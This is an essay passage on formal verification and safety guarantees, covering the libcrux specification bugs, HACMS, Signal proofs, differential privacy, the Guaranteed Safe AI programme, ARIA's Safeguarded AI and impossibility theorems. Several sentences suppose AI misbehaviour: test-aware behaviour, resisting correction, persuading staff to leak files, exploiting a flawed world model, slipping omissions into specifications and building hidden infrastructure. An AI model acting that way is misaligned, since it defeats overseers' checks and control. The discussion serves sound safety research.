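The number 1,664 belongs to the shortening step, which divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 1, the correct answer is 1,665, but the specification gives 2,496. The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software lists. For the fifth, d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, although Symbolic Software states that they disagree on all of them. The specification is wrong despite this overlap, and had been for 18 months.

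The running code used the correct formula, so it couldn't match the wrong specification, and anyone who tried to finish the proof would have found the mistake. Nobody did, because the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The missing checks also hid a false lemma that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit. Cryspen's status page listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the library must pass verification again. According to Symbolic Software, no automatic check ever verified the modules that the build system classed as slow. Both statements can be true if the checks ran but skipped those modules.

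Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. By March, Symbolic Software (2026), where Kobeissi works, was counting 16 bugs, one of which was that a program for secure web connections never checked certificates. The firm has an interest in the matter, since it describes itself as a consultancy that does security audits and in May announced a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries.

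The two sides also argued over conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's advisory, which appears in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

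Both accounts largely hold up on the technical question. None of Kobeissi's 13 cases involves a program that gave a wrong result despite a checked proof that it would give the right one. But a user who read "formally verified" could not tell which modules had such a proof, and the status page was wrong about at least one. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. He writes that the two projects differed in how they documented what they had verified and in whether their automatic checks ran the proofs.

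### Machines under attack, and proofs about machine code

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, ran the HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme from 2012 to 2017. At the start, professional hackers could take over the programme's small drone. Researchers then rebuilt the software of the drone and of an unmanned Boeing helicopter around verified components. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code meets its specification and keeps programs apart. In a later test, the hackers began with full control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the flight controls.

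Here the guarantee held against people who were trying to defeat it. It covered only whether one program can interfere with another, and nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly well or that its mission was good. One team's failure to break in is also limited evidence. The proofs about seL4 did not cover timing leaks, and in 2018 other researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to read data across boundaries that a processor is supposed to enforce.

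Formal software verification used to take specialists years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't establish that its output is correct, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 specified entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux.

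Besides ruling out crashes, the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents show, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a theft. The proofs are about the machine code of Signal's reference library, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them as it could a proof about the source code. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed three messages on paper, and nobody then had proved that a program implemented the protocol correctly. The Signal theorem includes that step. It still assumes that 26,000 trusted lines describe the processor and the attacker correctly, which people have to check by reading and testing.

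Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that human engineers still designed the specifications, which set out what the AI provers had to prove, though they draw on only a small number of proofs. Their main example is a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a cryptographic check. An AI prover showed that the function's answer never exceeds either of two limits, but a function that always answered 0 would also respect both limits and never shrink anything. The theorem printed for one of the limits also covers only calls in which no further input is due, a restriction the surrounding description leaves out.

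### Two theorems that engineers rely on every day

Claude Shannon's coding theorem of 1948 is probably the most successful guarantee in engineering. Suppose that a noisy line flips each bit with probability 0.11. If we send every bit three times and take the majority, the error rate falls to 3.4%, but we send data at a third of the speed. With five copies, it falls to 1.1% at a fifth of the speed. It looks as though ever greater reliability must cost ever more speed. Shannon proved that it doesn't. The line has a capacity of

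C = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which is about 0.5 for p = 0.11. At any rate below half a bit of data per transmitted bit, a suitable code can make errors as rare as we like. Above that rate, no code can.

Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist without supplying one that a machine can decode quickly. Engineers came close to the limit only in 1993, with turbo codes, and mobile phones now use codes that nearly reach it. The main assumption is that the noise is random with a known strength, and anyone can check it by sending known bits and counting the errors. A hostile jammer violates this assumption. If a quarter of the bits flip at random, the line still has a capacity of 0.19 bits per bit sent, but if a jammer chooses which quarter to flip, no code can guarantee correct decoding at any fixed rate above zero.

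On the first page of his paper, Shannon also set aside the meaning of messages, calling it irrelevant to the engineering problem. He didn't need to address it because his theorem applies regardless of what a message means or whether it is honest.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, comes closer to a human value. Data publishers used to remove names and hope for the best. Netflix did this with the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, and researchers identified some of them by comparing the ratings with public reviews. Dwork and colleagues instead defined a property of the procedure M that turns data into published statistics. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

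Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, any published result would have been almost as likely without a given person's data, if the privacy parameter ε is small. In a survey about drug use, for example, each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A user says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate the total. If 40% say yes, about 30% are users. The bound holds whatever computing power or other information an attacker has.

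The theorem leaves the choice of ε to people. An ε of 0.1 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 1.1, and an ε of 10 by a factor of up to 22,000. For the redistricting data from the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau set a total ε of 17.14 for the records about people, which corresponds to a factor of about 28 million. The bureau divided this total among many statistics, so the protection for any one of them is tighter, but the total alone rules out very little. Someone who reads only that a data set is "differentially private" can't tell whether the guarantee is strong or almost vacuous.

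The definition also leaves out harms that don't depend on taking part. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge smokers more whether or not they were in the study. The fifth link, between the model and the built system, has failed here too. The standard method adds random noise from a continuous range, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that, as a result, some published values could arise from one data set but not from its neighbour, so a careful reader could tell the two data sets apart. He also proposed a repair.

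### Does the right concept hold up under pressure?

Goodhart's law holds that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that this is avoidable. Suppose designers worry about a device leaking its internal signals by radio, and make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals. An attacker may still learn something. For example, let the signal be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the leak be its square. The correlation is zero because positive and negative signals cancel out, but an attacker who sees a leak of 4 knows that the signal is 2 or −2, which halves the possibilities.

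Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another, and here it is 1 bit out of 2. If designers make the mutual information zero, the leak looks the same whatever the signal is, so even a clever attacker can't learn anything about the signal from it. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under such pressure the "True Name" of a concept. He wants researchers to find the True Names of human values, insofar as such things exist, or of substitutes such as corrigibility.

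No real device has a mutual information of exactly zero, but the concept also tolerates small errors. If the leak carries at most 0.0001 bits about a secret, then by a standard inequality it raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most 0.6 percentage points. Like a uniform bound on a proxy, this limit holds however hard the attacker tries.

Even the right formal concept protects only what it covers. Zero mutual information through the radio signal doesn't rule out a leak through power consumption. Shannon proved that a one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, reveals nothing about the message if nobody uses the key twice. His concept of secrecy was right, but Soviet agencies broke its assumption during the Second World War by issuing some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers later read parts of about 3,000 messages.

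Wentworth grants that people sometimes succeed without a precise concept. Competition and reputation gave buyers decent nails long before economists had a theory of either. For a formulation to count as what he calls a True Name, researchers should show, by proof and by experiment, that systems which satisfy it also have the other properties people expect from the concept. Mutual information passes this test. Differential privacy passes for the risk of having one's data included, but doesn't cover other parts of privacy. Nobody has found a formulation of human values that passes.

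### What the successful cases have in common

One explanation of this record is that guarantees carry over when the guaranteed property is itself formal or measurable, when people can check the assumptions, and when people find and repair failures. The table lists what we need to test this explanation.

| Case | What the proof covers | Assumption that mattered | How to check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
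| Needham–Schroeder | Two parties share secrets | All participants are honest | Add a dishonest one to the model | Attack after 17 years, then a repair |
| VIPER | Upper levels of the design | Lower levels match them | Ask which levels have a proof | Lawsuit over the word "proved" |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | Servers follow the protocol | Network code, disk code and tools behave as expected | Ordinary tests, which catch 13 of 16 bugs | 16 bugs, none in the protocols |
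| Libcrux | Some modules match a specification | The specification is right and the build checks the proofs | Compare it with the standard, then finish and run every proof | Wrong keys from unverified code; specification errors for 18 months |
| CompCert | Translation preserves behaviour | Unverified stages work | Random programs | 11 bugs, none in the verified optimisation passes |
| Lean-zip | Decompression restores the data | Lean's runtime works | Malformed files | Two faults outside the verified code |
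| HACMS | Programs can't interfere with one another | Hardware matches the model | Hire attackers | Attackers stayed confined |
| Shannon's theorem | Reliable transmission below capacity | Noise is random | Send known bits and count errors | Codes close to the limit |
| Differential privacy | One record barely changes the result | ε is small and the noise is exact | Read ε and inspect the code | Sound, but ε is sometimes large |

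Every row has a formal property, so the first condition doesn't separate the successes from the failures. But having one does help people agree that something has failed. Once Lowe published his attack, anyone could see that Bob was talking to the wrong person. When people understood the property differently, as with IronFleet's duplicated requests or VIPER's "proof", they kept arguing about whether anything had failed.

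The second condition should be stronger and require that someone outside the project has actually tried to break each assumption. In nearly every failed case, somebody could have checked the assumptions, usually by simple means. For libcrux, comparing one line of the specification with the published standard would have exposed the rounding error. By this stronger standard, CompCert's verified passes and the helicopter's isolation deserve more trust than a new library with more theorems.

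Some failures are also harder to notice than others. Valsorda noticed the wrong keys because two computers disagreed. The errors in the specification changed no output, so no test of the running program could have revealed them. After Lowe's attack, Bob's records would have shown a normal conversation with Alice.

The third condition is partly circular, because a guarantee that failed and was repaired, such as Lowe's corrected protocol, is often counted as a success. Many guarantees became reliable through several rounds of failure and repair, so their record offers little reassurance where the first failure could be irreversible. The nine cases are also well known, which makes them a poor sample of guarantees in general.

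### How far "good values" fits

Some properties of AI systems resemble those proved in the successful cases. A developer might prove that an agent's commands can't reach files outside one directory, much as the HACMS researchers kept the camera's software away from the flight controls. Attackers could test that claim, and a breach would be easy to recognise. The guarantee would be strong because it would hold whatever the agent's goals were, but for that reason it would not be evidence that the goals are good. It would also cover only the routes in the formal model, so the agent could persuade an employee to copy a file for it without violating the theorem.

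"Good values" meets the three conditions much less well. It has no broadly accepted formal definition or measurement, and the available ones are proxies. Many of the assumptions concern people, whose error rates change with workload. Failures can be hard to recognise. A user may not know for years whether financial advice served them or somebody else, whereas anyone can compare a decompressed file with the original. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, while a compiler treats a test program like any other. Repair is less certain than with a compiler, because an agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to resist correction.

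Differential privacy is the most encouraging precedent. Privacy, like good conduct, looked too vague for a theorem until researchers defined one part of it with an adjustable bound and openly left out the rest. Someone could attempt the same with part of good conduct, for example by requiring that an assistant be almost equally likely to give any particular medical advice whether the patient is rich or poor. Engineers could test this with pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's wealth, and people would have to decide how large a difference in the advice to allow. The requirement would not ensure that the advice is good, since an assistant that gave everyone the same harmful advice would satisfy it.

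## What does the programme for guaranteed safe AI now claim?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known programme for putting guarantees on AI. They ask for a proof, or at least a probability bound, that a system stays within limits society has set, ideally after public deliberation. They don't try to define good values. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in AI, as well as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had made stronger claims a year earlier. Critics have mostly attacked those stronger claims. The UK agency ARIA, which funds work of this kind, has changed what it pays for.

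### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound that outsiders can audit. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because an output that fails the check never takes effect.

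Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it.

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect that an AI learns, or that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; at level 5, a specification that holds in every possible world |
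| Specification (0–7) | None, the impressions of human judges, or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties; rules with learned or AI-written parts | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; at level 7, everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or a set of tests | Automated attacks, up to a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A known limit on what the search has missed; a sound bound on the probability of failure; a proof short enough for people to check |

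"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But even a level 10 proof has every gap that its specification has, as the proof about Smith's factoring program did. A level 7 specification would fully settle what V should be. The paper's own examples, such as translating code or driving a car, need a much less complete specification.

People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then checks every case. Suppose a robot arm needs half a second to stop, and a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the arm begins to stop as soon as the person comes within 1 metre of its reach, the two cannot collide, whatever the person is thinking. If the person may also run at 8 metres per second,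 the margin has to be 4 metres. This method works well for collisions, but it's much harder to apply to an assistant that might mislead someone, because nobody has a comparable list of the ways people respond to a conversation.

The model may still be wrong, and the paper shows how to carry that doubt into the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model fails with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

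(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, even though the proof is correct in both cases. Someone has to estimate ε from observation, and the estimate has to hold for the outputs the AI chooses. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may settle on plans for which the model is wrong, just as an optimiser exploits a faulty proxy. As a partial precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising.

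### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They expect the powerful systems that people deploy to be ordinary programs rather than neural networks. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI systems would turn these into code that comes with a proof that it meets its specifications. Hardware around the world would run only this code. People would have to understand only the specifications and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

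"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the word "only" on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper argues that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

For a computer that the axioms describe completely, this is correct, because a proof could in principle go through every state. The physical world has no such description. If we assume that a door opens exactly when a relay closes, but nothing about who can reach the relay, we can't prove that the door stays shut, even if the relay is in a sealed vault that nobody can enter. If no proof exists, we learn only that our axioms allow a violation. A proof can also exist but be too long for anyone to find. So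 the theorem gives no reason to think that every system without a known proof has a flaw that an AI could exploit.

### A DNA synthesiser, in a narrow and a broad version

Tegmark and Omohundro apply their plan to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. Under the plan, DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety, and design software would reject any design that isn't provably safe for humans. The 2024 paper lists a narrower proposal, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", among tasks that don't need complex specifications. It also includes a broad proposal for an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound.

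In the narrow version, the specification could be a list of sequences from known pathogens. DNA is written in four chemical letters, and the machine might have to refuse any order that differs from a listed sequence by 10 letters or fewer. Biologists would choose the list and the margin. The world model would describe the machine, including the program that screens orders and the circuit that keeps the valves shut until the program approves an order. The verifier could then prove, as verifiers do for other software, that a refused order never opens the valves.

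The guarantee about the molecules has to be a probability bound, because chemical synthesis makes errors. Suppose the machine gets each letter wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, and never skips or adds a letter. A permitted order differs from any listed sequence in at least 11 letters. To match a particular listed sequence, a strand would need at least 11 specific errors, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10³³. If a run makes 10¹⁵ strands, the chance that any of them matches that sequence is at most 1 in 10¹⁸. A sticking valve would invalidate this bound, because the errors it caused would not be independent.

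This guarantee is informative, but it also holds for a machine that refuses every order, and for any machine if the list is empty. A buyer would need to read the list and add a clause specifying which orders the machine must accept. A harmful sequence that nobody has listed would still get through.

The broad version is meant to close that gap, and it changes all three parts.

| Part | Narrow version | Broad version |
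|---|---|---|
| Specification | Refuse listed sequences and near matches | Refuse anything that could harm people, accept what could help them |
| World model | The machine | The machine, and what its products do in human bodies |
| Verifier | A software proof and a bound on chemical errors | A bound on the risk of each sequence |
| Who can check the assumptions | Engineers can test the machine and biologists can review the list | Nobody can at present, for sequences that are new |

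### What the critics attack and what the defenders defend

In an online critique of both papers, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the threats are in the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander. With it they could show that the code had no internal faults of certain kinds, but not that the spacecraft would land. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

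Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus will do, you would have to simulate it in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

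A perfect model would also need data about the starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which no one can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer that state from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

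Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He replied that engineers don't have to verify whatever systems happen to exist, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Nor does a proof require a simulation. A weight on a spring obeys the equation

m · d²x/dt² = −kx,

where m is its mass, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes. So the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long we wait.

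The example refutes the idea that only a full simulation can support a proof. It also shows that a proof without one needs a simple quantity that controls the outcome and a guarantee that nobody pushes the weight. Engineers can arrange both for many machines, but biologists know of no such quantity for the effect of an unfamiliar virus on a patient.

Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested machines that can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The complaint is fair about this narrow version. But Dickson quotes the broad version from the same paper, and Tegmark and Omohundro demand something broader still, designs that are provably safe for humans. Each side can cite a passage that supports its reading, so a reader has to check which version a particular claim concerns.

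A supporter of verified software drew a more useful distinction. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as intended whatever an attacker sends it, but it's far harder to prove that the program will never harm something else. For example, its ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. The narrow specification for the DNA machine is feasible to prove because it concerns only what the machine makes, while the broad one concerns what those products do to everyone else.

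Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used, but he thinks many papers overclaim. His first complaint is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Researchers also can't simplify the task by treating the computer's numbers as exact. In standard double precision, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 because rounding drops the 1.

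Size alone may not be decisive, since Hu and colleagues certified purpose-built image classifiers of similar size, though only against small changes to a picture. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem by replacing the network with ordinary code, while Dalrymple and colleagues avoid it by checking outputs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that a tool which only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as somebody runs it in a loop that carries out its advice automatically.

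He also objects that the three-part framework just moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather have researchers list the threats directly and explain why each is or isn't a concern. He thinks proofs that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about world models. They write that every safety method assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down even if it never leads to a proof. They also argue that an AI able to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible wherever there is serious danger.

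That argument leaves out a difference between an attacker and a verifier. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can pick one with predictable effects, while a verifier has to be right about everything it approves. The verifier can reject whatever it can't predict, but then it also rejects new medicines, and a competitor without a verifier can go ahead with them.

In the discussion, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, not to prove that a general AI behaves well. Power stations, laboratories and computer chips would reject any request that came without a proof of compliance. A reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called the issue potentially huge and said his intended end state requires all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure. That depends on what governments and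 companies agree to, so no theorem can guarantee it.

### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA originally planned to use its £59m programme, Safeguarded AI, to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. According to the programme's first thesis, from early 2024, ARIA hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through only after verifying it.

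ARIA first dropped an £18m grant for a non-profit that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper. The funding page of its *Safeguarded AI* now marks that strand as cancelled. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the skills ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to think it more likely than not that he would select no team.

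ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. An update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to rapid progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can do little to reduce the danger from a capability if anyone can get that capability without one.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £18m goes to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where DARPA's verified helicopter software had shown what verification could do.

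Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the framework moves the problem. ARIA now funds work on those specifications and assumptions. Some projects are meant to help reviewers find edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. Others look for ways to let the people affected by a system deliberate about acceptable risks.

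The thesis also discusses Dickson's practical objection that, even if the proof about a DNA machine is correct, a buyer needs a way to know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open challenge, along with producing proofs that companies can share without revealing secrets. She also acknowledges that the benefit from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A dishonest agent can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but an agent that helps draft the specification could leave out a clause.

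### A common language for models

Engineers who want to verify a power grid have to combine electrical equations, control software, uncertain forecasts and perhaps a neural network. Specialists describe each of these in a different formalism. Ammann is betting that category theory can provide a common language. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C into one from A to C. Circuit diagrams and many other engineering diagrams have this form. The hope is that engineers can prove something about each component once and then combine the results.

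Suppose a controller switches a heater off whenever a thermometer reads 22°C or more, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1°C as long as no sunlight falls on it. Together, these statements imply that if no sunlight falls on the thermometer, the heater is off whenever the room is above 23°C. The conclusion includes the assumption about sunlight, so the next engineer can see it.

The mathematics doesn't determine which temperature is comfortable. If somebody sets the controller to 60°C, the same rules certify that the heater is off above 61°C. Moral gauge theory, by contrast, is an attempt to find moral truth in what stays the same when the framework changes. Ammann compares her ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases use. The model provides rules for combining tables, but programmers decide what the tables contain. The theory projects in ARIA's *Funded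 projects*, such as one on "double categorical systems theory", are likewise meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. This approach may fail for ordinary reasons, for example if the common language turns out to be too general for efficient computation.

Ammann also wants the tools to handle certificates that a neural network learns. Suppose a network gives every state of a system a risk score of zero or more, and the world model implies that the expected score never rises from one step to the next. If the system starts with a score of 1 and every dangerous state scores at least 100, a standard theorem shows that the chance of ever reaching one is at most 1 in 100. An AI can find the score by any method, because the checker only has to confirm those conditions.

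The result still depends on the world model. If the expected score in the real system can rise by 1% per step, the bound after n steps becomes 1.01ⁿ/100. From step 463, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

### Since May 2026

ARIA opened a call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* said £20m was available. ARIA later committed £22m to eight projects, according to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call accepts proposals on a rolling basis and offers each team £2.5m to £3.5m, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

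ARIA's task for these teams is much more like the narrow DNA machine than the broad one. The teams must prove key security properties of a particular piece of software, and state the proof's assumptions and the kinds of attacker it covers. They work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each verified system. These attacks can expose a false assumption, provided the attackers are allowed to go beyond the threats the proof covers.

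## Do proofs that alignment is impossible pass the same tests?

ARIA asks its teams to prove properties of particular programs. Other researchers use mathematics to argue that nobody can prove an AI system safe, or that no system can be both safe and capable. Their theorems also depend on definitions, assumptions and what words like "aligned" stand for, so readers can test them the same way they test guarantees.

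### Rice's theorem

Many of these arguments go back to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

The best-known case is whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing had already settled. Suppose a checker always answers this correctly. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

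But many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that adds 1 to a counter 10¹⁰⁰ times must eventually stop, because the number of rounds is fixed and each round is finite, even though no computer could finish the run. In a programming language where every loop must fix its number of rounds before it starts, every program stops, so a checker for that language can always return "stops". Other questions about those programs can still be undecidable, such as whether a program outputs 7 for some input, so designers have to choose restrictions that suit the property they want to check. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know".

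### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assume that a superintelligence includes every program a universal computer can run, with input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating such a program, which they show is infeasible. The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021.

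*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains the link to halting. If you add an unsafe command to the end of a harmless program, the new program does something unsafe if and only if the old one halts, so a perfect safety checker would also be a perfect halting checker. The argument doesn't depend on what the unsafe command does. If the command prints the letter q, the same proof shows that nobody can decide for every program whether it prints a q.

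CSER replies that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assume that the machine may run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that can't do this. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet we don't call people unpredictable in principle.

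That assumption looks less far-fetched now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But containing a program doesn't always require predicting what it will do. For example, the proof about the kernel in DARPA's helicopter holds no matter what program runs inside a compartment, though it doesn't cover a program that persuades someone to let it out.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. This treats a limit on predicting a whole class of programs as a limit on predicting each program in it. Python is expressive enough for Rice's theorem to apply, but a Python program that just prints "hello" is predictable.

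### Sound, complete and quick

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that take an AI system and return "aligned" or "unaligned". Such a procedure may have three virtues:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, over all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

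Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three, though any two are possible. An exact solver can be sound and complete for limited properties of small networks, but may take exponentially long. A quick method can be sound over a restricted set of inputs. A reward model's score is quick and can pass every good system, but also passes some bad ones.

The result rests on two theorems, one of which is about computation. For ordinary feedforward networks, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method is quick on every network. This limit comes from the hardest networks, which Hu and colleagues avoided by designing their image classifiers to be easy to certify. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

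The other theorem concerns evidence. A quick procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system may behave exactly like a misaligned one on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them.

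But by Agarwal's definition, the procedure receives the system, not just its answers. It can therefore read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and quick. Even a tester who can't read θ needs only one test, at x = 0.05. The output there is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so the verdict is right for every system except the one with θ equal to 0.05. Agarwal avoids this in the lower bound on the number of missed systems by choosing the standard for "aligned" after the tester has chosen the tests.

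The proof therefore covers only black-box testing, which limits the claim that the evidence barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. If P did equal NP, a procedure that read the network's weights could be sound, complete and quick for the NP-complete properties in the first theorem.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A quick, sound method certified up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the evidence theorem predicts, but the method uses the network's weights and runs no tests. The gap comes from the method's rough estimates. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a laptop could find its exact minimum by checking the corners of the pieces.

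Completeness is often the easiest of the three virtues to give up. A hospital that wants a safe system needs only one with a certificate, so it can use a procedure that fails to certify some other safe systems. Either way, Agarwal is right that a safety claim should specify which virtue it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

### Never making a false claim

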